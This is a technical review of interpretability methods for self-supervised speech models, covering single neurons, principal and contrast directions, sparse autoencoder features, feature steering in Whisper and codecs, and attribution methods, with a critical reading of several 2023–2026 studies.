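Editing a recording tests one named property at a time, but it needs software that can change that property and nothing else. Researchers can instead look for the property in a dimension of the vectors the network computes. They could then examine pitch or voicing directly, without deciding which stretch of sound represents it.

An interpretable dimension, such as one that tracks pitch, need not be one of the network's own coordinates. Any direction $v$ of length one will do, and the value of a vector $x$ on it is the dot product $x\cdot v$. A layer with 768 coordinates has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose among them. They mostly use these four:

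| Kind of dimension | What it is | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One of the network's own coordinates | The network's architecture |
| Principal direction | The direction along which a set of vectors varies most, or the next most at right angles to it | The spread of the data |
| Contrast direction | The difference between the average vectors of two groups of sounds | Labels that researchers supply |
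| Sparse autoencoder feature | One entry in a large learned dictionary of directions | A second network, trained to rebuild the vectors from a few entries |

### More properties than coordinates

Neurons are the most convenient dimensions to use because they need no further computation, but a single neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026).

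Suppose a layer has two coordinates but has to represent laughter, sirens and barking. It can give them directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0) for laughter, (−0.5, 0.87) for a siren and (−0.5, −0.87) for a bark. The first coordinate then responds to all three sounds, and its value alone doesn't distinguish a siren from a bark.

The next layer can still recover the three sounds if it measures the vector along each direction and ignores negative values. For laughter alone, the values are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only laughter registers. For laughter and a siren together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both register at half strength. If all three sounds occur at once, the vectors cancel and nothing registers. Superposition therefore saves space only when few of the represented things occur at once.

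### Single neurons

In 2024, before most of the work on speech described below, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, looked for neurons tied to speech sounds, gender and pitch. They used MelHuBERT, a relative of HuBERT, and examined the 3,072 coordinates in the middle of each feed-forward layer. The nonlinear function there acts on every coordinate separately, so these axes are not an arbitrary choice. The search has four steps:

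1. In each frame, count the 1 percent of neurons with the largest absolute values (about 31) as active.
2. For each speech sound within a group, such as "ah" spoken by women, keep the neurons that are active in more than 1 percent of its frames, which is more often than chance.
3. Put a neuron in the group's set $N_i$ if it passes for at least 80 percent of the group's sounds.
4. Remove every neuron that is also in another group's set. The rest are the group neurons, and the property neurons are all the group neurons together:

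$$G_i = N_i\setminus\bigcup_{j\neq i}N_j,\qquad P=\bigcup_i G_i$$

To test these neurons, Lin and colleagues set the output weights of one group's neurons to zero in a version of the model trained to identify speakers. Erasing the female neurons raised the error rate by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. Erasing the male neurons raised it by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women.

The classifier does seem to use these neurons, since general damage to the network would be unlikely to have such a selective effect. But it may not use gender itself, because its task was to recognise individuals, and neurons active for women's voices may carry the details that distinguish one woman from another.

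The definition is also looser than the name "female neuron" suggests. A neuron that passes the test for 80 percent of the sounds spoken by women and 75 percent of those spoken by men counts as female. Many of the gender neurons are also pitch neurons, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the correlation between gender and pitch in real voices. Superposition isn't needed to explain such a neuron, but the method still can't determine whether "gender" or "pitch" is the right name for it.

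### Principal directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors is most spread out. Each later direction captures the most remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The method uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each direction represents.

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) describe an early application to speech in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*. They studied recurrent networks trained to predict upcoming frames. They averaged the vectors for each of 40 speakers and for each of 39 speech sounds, then ran PCA separately on the two sets of averages. In the largest network, the average similarity between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its closest speech-sound direction was 0.13, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same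 direction.

That result is less remarkable than it looks, because the network's vectors have 512 coordinates and random directions in such a space would score about 0.1 on the same measure. The comparison with untrained networks is stronger evidence. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the first two speaker directions and the first two speech-sound directions were strongly aligned in a copy of the same network with random weights, so training had apparently separated them.

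Mohamed's team also removed the speaker directions one at a time and measured how much variation remained among the speech-sound averages. By this measure, speaker and speech-sound information were largely separate in all six trained models, including HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. An untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high in its last layers, but lower than the trained models.

If two kinds of information lie at right angles, researchers can remove one and leave the other. To remove direction $v$ from a vector $z$, Liu and colleagues subtracted the part of $z$ that lies along it:

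$$z' = z-(z\cdot v)\,v$$

Removing all 40 speaker directions from the largest network raised a linear classifier's error in identifying speakers from 0.45 to 82.3 percent. Its error in identifying speech sounds barely changed, from 25.2 to 25.4 percent. For speakers who had not been used to find the directions, the speaker-identification error rose only to 65.5 percent.

These experiments treat speaker information as a single block. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues instead looked for separate properties of a voice, such as loudness. They focused on layer 6 of WavLM-Large, partly because it already had a vocoder, a network that turns vectors back into sound. They averaged the layer's vectors over each utterance in a 100-hour collection of read English and computed 50 principal directions of those averages. They then compared the values along each direction with twelve properties in a set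 of 100 utterances.

The vocoder allowed a stricter test than correlation. To shift dimension $i$, they added a multiple of its direction to every frame and resynthesised the speech:

$$x_n^{\text{mod}} = x_n+\alpha\,\sigma_i\,v_i$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the dimension, so $\alpha=2$ means a shift of two standard deviations. The table lists the main properties each dimension tracked and whether they changed with the shift. Jitter and shimmer are small irregularities in a voice's pitch and loudness, respectively, and the harmonic-to-noise ratio measures the amount of tone in the voice relative to noise.

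| Dimension | What it tracks | What followed when the dimension was shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pitch, gender, jitter, harmonic-to-noise ratio | Pitch, but not jitter or the harmonic-to-noise ratio |
| 2 | Intensity, speaking rate | Intensity |
| 4 | Second formant | Second formant |
| 11 | Balance of high and low frequencies, zero-crossing rate | Both |
| 14 | Shimmer | Nothing systematic |
| 24 | Third formant | Third formant |
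| 26 | First formant | Nothing systematic |

Shifting dimension 1 varied the average pitch between 100 and 300 hertz, though shifts beyond four standard deviations had little further effect. The same shifts changed intensity by about 5 decibels, or roughly a threefold change in power. This is small compared with the effect of dimension 2, which varied intensity between 40 and 70 decibels. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues conclude that pitch and intensity can be controlled largely independently.

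The failures show that a dimension can correlate with a property without controlling it. Jitter correlated more strongly with dimension 1 than with any other dimension, but changing dimension 1 didn't change jitter. Jitter may only accompany pitch and gender across speakers, or the vocoder may be unable to reproduce it. Speaking rate is a clearer example. It correlates with dimension 2, but dimension 2 could hardly control it, because adding the same vector to every frame leaves the number of frames unchanged.

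The small sample is another reason for caution. The 100 utterances came from ten speakers, so any property that stays nearly constant for a speaker, such as gender, had few independent cases.

PCA can also combine correlated properties into one dimension. Suppose a network encodes pitch and vocal-tract resonance along perpendicular axes with equal variance, and the two properties have a correlation of 0.6 across speakers. The first principal direction then lies halfway between the axes and accounts for 80 percent of the variance of each property. A researcher who compared this dimension only with pitch would call it a pitch dimension. Dimension 1 of WavLM, which tracks pitch, gender and two measures of voice quality, may be a mixture of this kind.

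### Contrast directions

Researchers who already know which property they want can build a direction from labelled examples. In *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) did this for phonological features, the properties that distinguish speech sounds. The sounds /b/ and /d/ are voiced, meaning that the vocal folds vibrate, while /p/ and /t/ are their voiceless counterparts. If a model has a consistent direction for voicing, the difference between /d/ and /t/ should turn /p/ into /b/:

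$$r_{[b]}\approx r_{[p]}+\big(r_{[d]}-r_{[t]}\big)$$

They tested 236 such sets of four sounds in English and 468 in recordings of 95 other languages. For a set to pass, the computed /b/ had to be more similar to real examples of /b/ than other sounds were, but less similar to them than two real examples of /b/ were to each other. They used the best layer of each model.

| Representation | English (%) | 95 other languages (%) |
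|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92 | 93 |
| HuBERT | 94 | 45 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61 | 39 |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients | 19 | 19 |
| Spectrogram | 0 | 0 |

All three models learned only from English speech, and 68 percent of the sets from other languages include a sound that English lacks. WavLM's score on the sets from other languages is therefore strong evidence that its directions for these features are not specific to English.

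The gap between the models and the cepstral coefficients is less certain. When Choi and colleagues cut each sound out of the recording before computing the coefficients, the coefficients' success rates rose to 67 percent in English and 50 percent in the other languages. Those rates are higher than wav2vec 2.0's on both sets and higher than HuBERT's on the other languages. They suspect the improvement comes from normalising the loudness of each sound separately.

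A general voicing direction is the average representation of all voiced consonants minus that of all voiceless ones. Multiples of such directions, from −5 to 5, were added to single sounds in WavLM's last layer, and 3,000 utterances were resynthesised per direction. All eight directions tested changed the expected acoustic measurement in the expected way, and the change was mostly gradual. Larger multiples of the voicing direction made voicing start earlier around a /b/. The rounding direction lowered the formants of the vowel in "see", moving it towards a front rounded vowel that English does not have.

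A contrast direction contains everything that differs between the two groups, including differences the researcher didn't intend. A direction built from a single pair such as /b/ and /p/ has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the one built from all consonants. Choi and colleagues think this is because the sounds in a pair often differ in more than one feature. A few hundred varied examples give a nearly stable direction.

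Even the full directions overlap. The directions for nasal, voiced and sonorant sounds (sonorants have largely unobstructed airflow, as in /m/ and /l/) point partly the same way, because nasals are always sonorant and sonorants are almost always voiced. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a shift of 1 along the first is also a shift of 0.5 along the second. More data won't remove this overlap, because it comes from how languages combine these features.

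### Sparse autoencoders

Neither PCA nor a handful of contrasts can recover the three sounds in the two-coordinate example. PCA returns at most two directions there, and a contrast requires somebody to suspect in advance that sirens matter. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for a dictionary with more directions than the layer has coordinates. It computes a list of feature activations $f(x)$ and rebuilds the vector from them:

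$$f(x)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat x$ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its activation. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. In the Top-k version, it keeps only the $k$ largest. Earlier versions instead add a penalty for large activations to the training objective.

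If the layer stores many features in superposition, with few active at once, then finding those features should be the most efficient way to reconstruct its vectors from a few directions. But the training objective rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so a learned feature need not correspond to something a person could name.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each layer has 768 coordinates, and each dictionary has eight times as many features (6,144). They set $k$ to 50 but applied the limit across each batch of frames, so complicated frames can use more than 50 features and simple ones fewer. On average, less than 1 percent of the dictionary is active.

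They also tried EnCodec, a network that compresses audio, but dropped it because its representation was not sparse enough. Its SAE ended up with only about as many active features as the layer had coordinates, so superposition may describe some audio networks better than others.

### Giving the features names

An SAE produces numbered features, and somebody has to find out what each one tracks. Aparin and colleagues tried several ways. In the simplest, they searched for features whose activation separates recordings with a given label from all others. They accepted a feature if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 at any threshold. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases that are found.)

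Feature 6106 in layer 4 of HuBERT detects whispering with a modest F1 score of 0.6. If its precision and recall are equal, four in ten detections are wrong, so calling it "the whispering feature" would overstate its reliability. Other features passed the test for detecting laughter, sighing and sneezing, but the search found none that reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

For speech sounds, a feature was given a phoneme label if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. A test frame counted as correct if at least one of its active features had the right label. By this measure, 92 percent of frames were correct for Whisper's last layer and 89 percent for HuBERT's. The test is lenient because a frame with around 50 active features can have several wrong labels as well as the right one.

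Automatic naming of features worked better for general sounds than for speech. A captioning model described the moments when a feature was active, and a language model merged the descriptions into names such as "birds chirping" and "ringing alarms". But a feature that was active on the syllable "ba" was named "a man is speaking". The captioning model was trained mainly on music and sound effects, so it missed the phonetic detail.

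### Whether training again gives the same features

If a second SAE, trained on the same vectors from a different random start, finds different features, then the features depend partly on the particular dictionary and not only on the speech model. Aparin and colleagues counted a feature as matched if it and some feature in the second dictionary were both active on more than half of the frames where either was active. Two features that are each active on 300 frames would have to share more than 200 of them.

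Their abstract reports that over 50 percent of features stay consistent across random seeds. The published counts, expressed here as shares of the 6,144 features in HuBERT's dictionaries, show that this depends heavily on the layer and on the recordings:

| HuBERT layer | Speech (%) | Sound events (%) | Music (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 29 | 23 | 25 |
| 7 | 48 | 37 | 41 |
| 10 | 70 | 44 | 55 |
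| 12 | 51 | 30 | 37 |

The claim holds for speech in layers 10 and 12 and for music in layer 10. It fails everywhere else in the table, and by a wide margin in the early layers. Features that are never active on the test recordings can't be matched, so the share of matches is probably higher among the active features. In layer 1, though, only a quarter of the features matched even those from halfway through the same training run, which suggests that they had not settled. The tables include no second random seed for Whisper, so its stability across seeds is unknown.

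Layer 1 is also among the layers where Aparin and colleagues report features for whispering and laughter. Those features may well be among the stable ones, but the counts don't show whether they are. Features also rarely match across speech models. Between HuBERT and Whisper, at most 3 percent matched on speech.

### One feature, one concept?

The abstract of *AudioSAE* states that erasing a concept requires removing only 19 to 27 percent of the features. In a dictionary of 6,144 features, that is about 1,150 to 1,650, which seems like a lot if each feature is supposed to stand for one thing.

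The experiment used recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. Aparin and colleagues removed features in order of how well each one separated the letter "A" from other vowels, and retrained a classifier after each removal. After 1,152 removals, or 19 percent of the features, the classifier could hardly recognise "A", but it still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27 percent were gone. The range of 19 to 27 percent therefore runs from the point where the classifier loses "A" to the point where it starts to fail on the other vowels, and doesn't describe how concepts vary in size.

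"One feature, one concept" can mean that each feature responds to only one concept, or that each concept is represented by only one feature. The erasure experiment counts against only the second meaning. One feature might be active at the start of the vowel, another at its end, and others when the speaker has a deep or high voice. Each could have a clear name, and removing any one would leave the others to represent the vowel.

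Other results also suggest this kind of redundancy. One or two of the best features were enough to tell a vowel from the others, and 10 to 150 were enough to tell women from men or clean speech from noisy speech, but erasing a speaker's accent took around 2,000 features. One or two of HuBERT's own neurons were also enough for the vowels, so the dictionary was no more selective than single neurons on that test.

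The number of features that must be removed also depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, erasing a vowel took only 160 to 400 features, or 3 to 6 percent. Aparin and colleagues prefer the version without the penalty because it can use any faint trace that remains, but they concede that it was unstable because there were more features than training examples. The 19 percent is therefore better read as an estimate from one demanding and somewhat unreliable test than as the size of the concept.

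An explanation that lists the five most active features can omit hundreds of others that carry the same information.

### Steering Whisper with its features

Whisper sometimes writes words when nobody is speaking. Aparin and colleagues used SAE features to reduce these errors, which tests whether the features affect the model's output. They trained a classifier to predict from the features when Whisper would mistake other sounds for speech, and selected the 100 features with the largest weights. During transcription, they shifted each feature by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that made the mistake less likely.

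A recording without speech counted as a mistake if Whisper gave it less than a 50 percent probability of containing no speech. The table gives the share of such mistakes on three collections without speech, and the word error rate on ordinary read speech. The contrast direction is the difference between the average vectors of mistaken and correctly rejected recordings.

| Setting | General noise (%) | Sound events (%) | Background noise (%) | Word error rate (%) |
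|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 33 | 27 | 51 | 5.1 |
| SAE inserted, no steering | 31 | 24 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Contrast direction | 20 | 15 | 32 | 5.3 |
| 100 SAE features, α = 1 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 5.5 |
| 100 SAE features, α = 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 98.4 |

Aparin and colleagues report a 70 percent reduction in mistakes, from an average of 37 percent to 11. Some of that comes from replacing Whisper's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, which lowers the average to 30 percent even without steering, mostly because of the background noise. Steering then cuts that 30 percent by a little over 60 percent. The effect generalises, since the researchers chose the features using sound events alone and mistakes also fell on the other two collections.

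Steering with an SAE worked better than steering with the contrast direction but caused slightly more word errors, and at $\alpha=3$ it left Whisper unable to transcribe speech. It didn't require anyone to know what the 100 features represented. The result shows that these features influence Whisper's detection of speech, but it doesn't explain that detection in terms of named properties.

### Accent in audio codecs

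Audio codecs compress a recording into a short code and rebuild the sound with a decoder, which makes edits audible. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on four codecs and tried to tell American from British speakers using three inputs: the features themselves, only a record of which features were active, and only the sorted activation strengths.

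Whether accent information lay more in which features were active or in how strongly they were active depended on the codec. For DAC, a codec designed to preserve the sound, keeping only the strengths lowered the F1 score by 3 to 5 points at the sparsest setting, while keeping only the positions lowered it by 10 to 12. For Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, whose training also included imitating a speech model such as HuBERT, the score fell by 19 to 39 points with only the strengths and by 7 to 10 with only the positions. An explanation that listed only which features were active would therefore miss much of what DAC encodes about accent.

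In a second paper under the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) steered gender, age and accent in five codecs by changing the 30 features most associated with each group, then used classifiers to judge the rebuilt speech. Gender moved towards the target in both directions, though less in some codecs. Age and accent responded unevenly, and steering in EnCodec never made young speakers sound older than they did in its unsteered reconstruction. Changing random features had smaller effects in Mimi, the only codec where they ran this control. Steering also generally made words harder to recognise and reduced sound quality, so the selected features affected more than the trait they were chosen for.

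### From control to use

The resynthesis experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation does, but only about how a vocoder or decoder uses a direction. When a shift along WavLM's first principal direction raises the pitch, the vocoder must be using that direction to set pitch. A vocoder has to give the voice some pitch, but a classifier of spoken commands built on the same vectors does not, so it may ignore the direction.

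The information that a direction represents may not reach the classifier in a readable form. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues found their directions in layer 6 of a 24-layer model, but many classifiers take their input from the last layer. Mohamed and colleagues identified speakers less accurately from the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 than from a network with random weights. Training a classifier can also change the representation. When Lin and colleagues trained MelHuBERT further to identify speakers, its activity patterns for gender and pitch became much more distinct, so a direction named in the original model might need checking again.

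A failed resynthesis doesn't rule a dimension out either. In WavLM, jitter in the resynthesised voice did not change with its dimension, but if the vocoder can't reproduce such small irregularities, a classifier trained to detect voice disorders might still detect them from the same vectors. Testing this requires measuring how the classifier's score changes with the dimension, which neither the correlation nor the resynthesised voice shows.

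## From an interpretable dimension to a prediction

Measuring how a classifier's output depends on an interpretable dimension takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer and treat everything after it as a function $f$ that turns the layer's vector $h$ into one output. For a classifier this is usually a logit, the score of one class before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
2. Rewrite $h$ as a sum of chosen directions, $h=\sum_k z_kd_k$, where $d_k$ is the direction of dimension $k$ and $z_k$ is its value in this recording.
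3. Score each dimension's effect on the output.
4. Change the dimension, run the rest of the network again, and check that the output moves as the score predicts.

Choosing a layer involves a compromise. In the layer just before the output, $f$ is simple and the scores can be exact, but the vector may contain little information beyond the prediction. Pitch and voicing may be easier to find in an earlier layer, but a long non-linear computation still separates that layer from the output.

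### Linear heads

A linear head computes $b+u\cdot h$, where $u$ is its weight vector. Substituting the rewritten form of $h$ gives

$$\text{logit}=b+u\cdot\sum_k z_kd_k=b+\sum_k w_kz_k,\qquad w_k=u\cdot d_k$$

so dimension $k$ contributes exactly $w_kz_k$. Suppose three dimensions have the values $z=(2.0,\ 0.5,\ 1.0)$ and the weights $w=(0.6,\ -1.0,\ 0.1)$. They contribute 1.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and the logit is $b+0.8$. The second dimension has the largest weight, but the first contributes more because its value is larger.

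The household command classifier has this form from its utterance vector onwards. That vector is an average over $T$ frames, so we can also split each contribution over time, with frame $t$ adding $w_kz_{t,k}/T$.

These numbers explain one logit, but the classifier chooses the class with the highest logit. If the head for "increase" also gives the first dimension a weight of 0.6, that dimension adds 1.2 to both logits and doesn't affect the choice between them. To explain why the model chose "decrease" over "increase", we have to use the difference between the two heads' weights as the weight in the formula.

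The contributions are also measured from a baseline of zero. If the first dimension averages 1.9 over all recordings, this recording's value of 2.0 is close to average, and the dimension contributes only $w_k(z_k-\bar z_k)=0.6\times0.1=0.06$ relative to that average. If the second dimension averages 0, it still contributes −0.5, which makes it the main reason this recording's logit differs from the average.

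### Non-linear heads

When $f$ is not linear, the weight of a dimension depends on the values of the others. The three usual scores are gradient times activation, integrated gradients (here along a line between two internal vectors instead of two recordings), and ablation:

$$\mathrm{GA}_k=z_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k},\qquad \mathrm{IG}_k=(z_k-z_k')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(z'+\alpha(z-z')\big)}{\partial z_k}\,d\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{AB}_k=f(z)-f(z_{k\to r_k})$$

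Here $z'$ is the baseline vector, and $z_{k\to r_k}$ is $z$ with dimension $k$ set to a reference value, usually zero or the dimension's average. For a linear head and a baseline of zero, all three scores equal $w_kz_k$. Two small examples show how they come apart:

| Output | Values | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Ablation to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂ = 6 | (2, 3) | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
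| min(z₁, 1) = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the product, removing either dimension removes the whole output, so the ablation scores add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients divide the output between the two dimensions. In the second example, the output is saturated, so the gradient does not reflect the dimension's effect at all.

Gradient times activation is cheap, because one backward pass scores every dimension at once. It also has a clear meaning as a forecast of ablation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, start from a specified edit $\Delta(h)$ to the vector and define its attribution as the first-order effect on the output, averaged over inputs:

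$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla f(h)\big]$$

Setting a feature to zero subtracts $z_kd_k$, so the forecast is minus the gradient times the activation. In four pairs of text models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), this forecast had the right sign for 91 to 97 percent of the single-feature ablations that had any effect.

They compared it with a forecast from linear regression, which uses only how a feature's activation and the output vary together across prompts. It had the right sign in 17 to 35 percent of cases. It can do worse than random guessing because it sometimes predicts no change, for instance when the feature is active only at positions that the regression leaves out.

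In one of their examples, a model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical importance measure ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues also prove that such statistics generally cannot determine the effect of an edit. Two networks can agree on every natural input and still respond differently when an experimenter moves a vector in a direction that natural inputs never take. This result is relevant to the many speech studies that choose or name their features by correlation, even though the experiments used text.

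Integrated gradients need more computation at some layers than at others. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) adapts them to models that score how similar two sentences are, and measures how far the attributions are from adding up to the score. In one model, 50 integration steps reduced this error to about 0.005 for layer 9. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps to reach about 0.002, and the attributions to earlier layers had not converged after 2,500. In a second model of the same depth, the attributions to every layer converged within 2,500 steps, so the number of steps has to be checked for each model.

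One can also trace an internal dimension's score back to the recording. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) uses gradients to trace the important features of a clinical text model back to the input words. In a speech model, the same step would show which moments in the recording activated a voicing feature that mattered for the output.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

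An SAE rebuilds a vector only approximately, so an exact account needs one more term. With $e$ for the reconstruction error and $b_{\text{dec}}$ for the decoder's constant, the vector is $h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_kz_kd_k+e$, and a linear head gives

$$\text{logit}=b+u\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_kw_kz_k+u\cdot e$$

The last term, the error, is the part of the logit that no feature explains. If the constants are zero, the features add up to 0.8, and the model's logit is 1.1, the error is 0.3.

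A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that this part is small. Suppose $h$ has length 10, $u$ has length 1, and the logit is 1. An error of length 0.5 is only 0.25 percent of the squared length of $h$, so the reconstruction would count as excellent. But if the error points along $u$, it accounts for 0.5, or half the logit. SAE training penalises all errors of the same length equally, whether or not the classifier is sensitive to them.

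Ablation experiments therefore need a way to handle the reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes this error on the original input, adds it back and holds it fixed while setting features to zero. The model then gives exactly its original output when no feature is ablated, so any change comes from removing the feature and not from the reconstruction error.

### How the choice of axes changes the answer

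A linear head's contributions are exact, but they depend on the choice of axes. Take values $h=(1,2)$ and weights $u=(1,1)$, which give a logit of 3. On the model's own axes, the two dimensions contribute 1 and 2. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to point along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. The values become 2.12 and 0.71, the weights become 1.41 and 0, and the first dimension contributes the entire logit of 3.

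For any linear head, researchers can place an axis along $u$ without changing the model, and that single dimension will carry everything in the output except the constant. Finding that one dimension explains a prediction is therefore informative only if they had some other reason to choose that axis.

Overlapping axes can even reverse the sign of a contribution. If the first axis stays at (1, 0) but the second becomes (1, 1), the vector is −1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1), and the contributions are −1 and 4. The first axis's contribution has gone from 1 to −1, although its direction and weight have not changed. The phonological directions of Choi and colleagues overlap in this way, so the contribution of "voiced" could depend on whether "sonorant" is also included. With an SAE, the contributions are even less constrained, because its large dictionary can offer several sparse descriptions of the same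 vector.

The effect of a fully specified edit doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Adding (0.5, 0) to $h$ raises the logit by 0.5 whichever axes are used to describe the edit. People who disagree about every other dimension can therefore check a claim such as "moving the vector this far along the pitch direction lowers the logit by 0.5", although they still need evidence that the direction represents pitch.

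The architecture sometimes gives a reason to prefer the model's own axes, as in the middle of a feed-forward layer, where the non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately. There is less reason to prefer them for the vectors passed between layers, but even there, different sets of axes are not entirely interchangeable. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that the extreme activations of large language models occupy fixed coordinates, largely regardless of the input.

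Evidence that doesn't involve the prediction would provide better support. Researchers could fix the directions using one set of recordings, show on another set that each direction tracks a measured property, and show that shifting along a direction changes its own property more than the others. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues came close to this with pitch and intensity.

### A detector of Parkinson's disease

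*From Black Box to Biomarker* (Plantinga, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies most of this procedure to a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease. The recordings are of 208 people with the disease and 52 without it, who described a picture in French or English. A frozen Whisper-small encoder turned each recording into frames, and a small trained classifier combined the frames into one vector by attention pooling, a weighted average with learned weights. The classifier reached an F1 score of 81.1 on 32 held-out speakers, balanced for disease, sex and language.

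The researchers placed an SAE directly after the pooling, so that each recording of up to 30 seconds got one set of features. Because they had so few patients, they used a dictionary of only 64 entries. Replacing the pooled vector with the SAE's reconstruction lowered F1 by less than 2 points, so the reconstruction error probably changed few decisions.

They named the entries by correlating them with 33 properties of the speech and the speaker. Spectral flux measures how much the spectrum changes from one moment to the next, and spectral flatness measures how noise-like it is. The table shows the rank correlations for the four entries with the strongest associations.

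| Entry | Closest property | Entry and property | Entry and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Spectral flux | 0.851 | −0.943 |
| 26 | Spectral flatness | 0.816 | 0.975 |
| 6 | Harmonic-to-noise ratio | −0.682 | 0.794 |
| 13 | Language spoken | 0.738 | −0.239 |

The pooling weights were highest where the recording was quiet. Plantinga and colleagues conclude that the detector relies largely on spectral flux and flatness in low-energy regions. This fits the effects of the disease, which can make articulation less dynamic and the voice breathier.

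The correlations are strong, but they don't separate the two properties. Entries 26 and 61 both correlate so strongly with the prediction that, if the correlations come from the same recordings, the entries' correlation with each other must be −0.84 or more negative. They may be two versions of the detector's overall score, since the SAE sits just before the output of a network trained to make one yes-or-no decision. Any property that differs between patients and controls would then correlate with both.

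The named properties also may not be the whole explanation, since a classifier trained on a set of vocal features that included spectral flux reached an F1 of only 65.9. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that Whisper may be better at finding the relevant moments, or may use information about language that the acoustic features lack.

The claim about quiet regions is based on attention weights. Whisper's encoder has already mixed information across the frames being weighted, so a high weight at a pause doesn't show that the detector used the sound of breathing.

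Ablation would help with most of these questions, and with 64 entries it would take only 64 quick runs of a very small network, but the study doesn't include it. It would be useful for the language entry, for example. That entry correlates only weakly with the prediction, which suggests that the detector represents the language without basing its decision on it. But the entry could still change how much the other entries count, as the researchers suggest, and a correlation with the prediction could miss that.

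Plantinga and colleagues also found that spectral flux and entry 61 correlated with the MRI-measured volume of the putamen, a brain region involved in motor control. This supports flux as a sign of the disease, but it is weaker evidence about the detector, because an entry that tracks the overall disease score should correlate with many effects of the disease.

### Dimension 414

*Dimension 414 and Minimal Embedding Dimensions for Phonetic Feature Encoding in WavLM* (Sivalingam and Thayasivam, 2025) used integrated gradients to score the individual dimensions of WavLM Base's 768-dimensional vectors. The researchers trained 39 probes on these vectors to detect whether a sound is voiced, a fricative or a nasal, with one probe for each property at each of 13 layers (counting the convolutional output). Each probe had one hidden layer of 200 units. They then computed integrated gradients from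 a baseline of zero to each of 560 test frames and averaged the scores for each dimension.

Dimension 414 came first in 38 probes and second in the remaining one. Its average score was positive for voicing and negative for fricatives and nasals. Its rank correlations with some formant properties, such as the bandwidth of the first formant in layer 1, were at least 0.7 in absolute value. Sivalingam and Thayasivam conclude that WavLM concentrates phonetic information in a few dimensions, with 414 playing a central role.

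The attributions explain the probes the researchers built, not WavLM itself. WavLM was not used to classify sounds as voiced or unvoiced, and the calculation involved none of its later layers. The researchers also masked all but the highest-scoring dimensions to see how many a probe needed, but they again measured only the probe's performance. The result therefore shows which dimensions a probe relied on when it had all 768 available, and a speech recogniser built on WavLM could rely on others.

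Dimension 414 may also lead because its values are large. Integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, so a coordinate far from zero can get a high score without distinguishing between frames. Suppose one coordinate is always close to 50 and has a weight of 0.02, while another is 1 for voiced frames and −1 for voiceless ones and has a weight of 0.5. The first contributes about 1 to every frame, and the second contributes 0.5 or −0.5. If half the frames are voiced, the second coordinate's average score is 0, even though it is the only one that separates voiced from voiceless frames.

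The signs fit this explanation. A large, nearly constant coordinate would act like the constant $b$, which shifts the probe towards the more common answer. Most speech sounds are voiced, but most are not fricatives or nasals, so such a coordinate would tend to score positively for voicing and negatively for the other two. If coordinate 414 tracked only voicing, its negative score for nasals would be harder to explain, because nasals are voiced.

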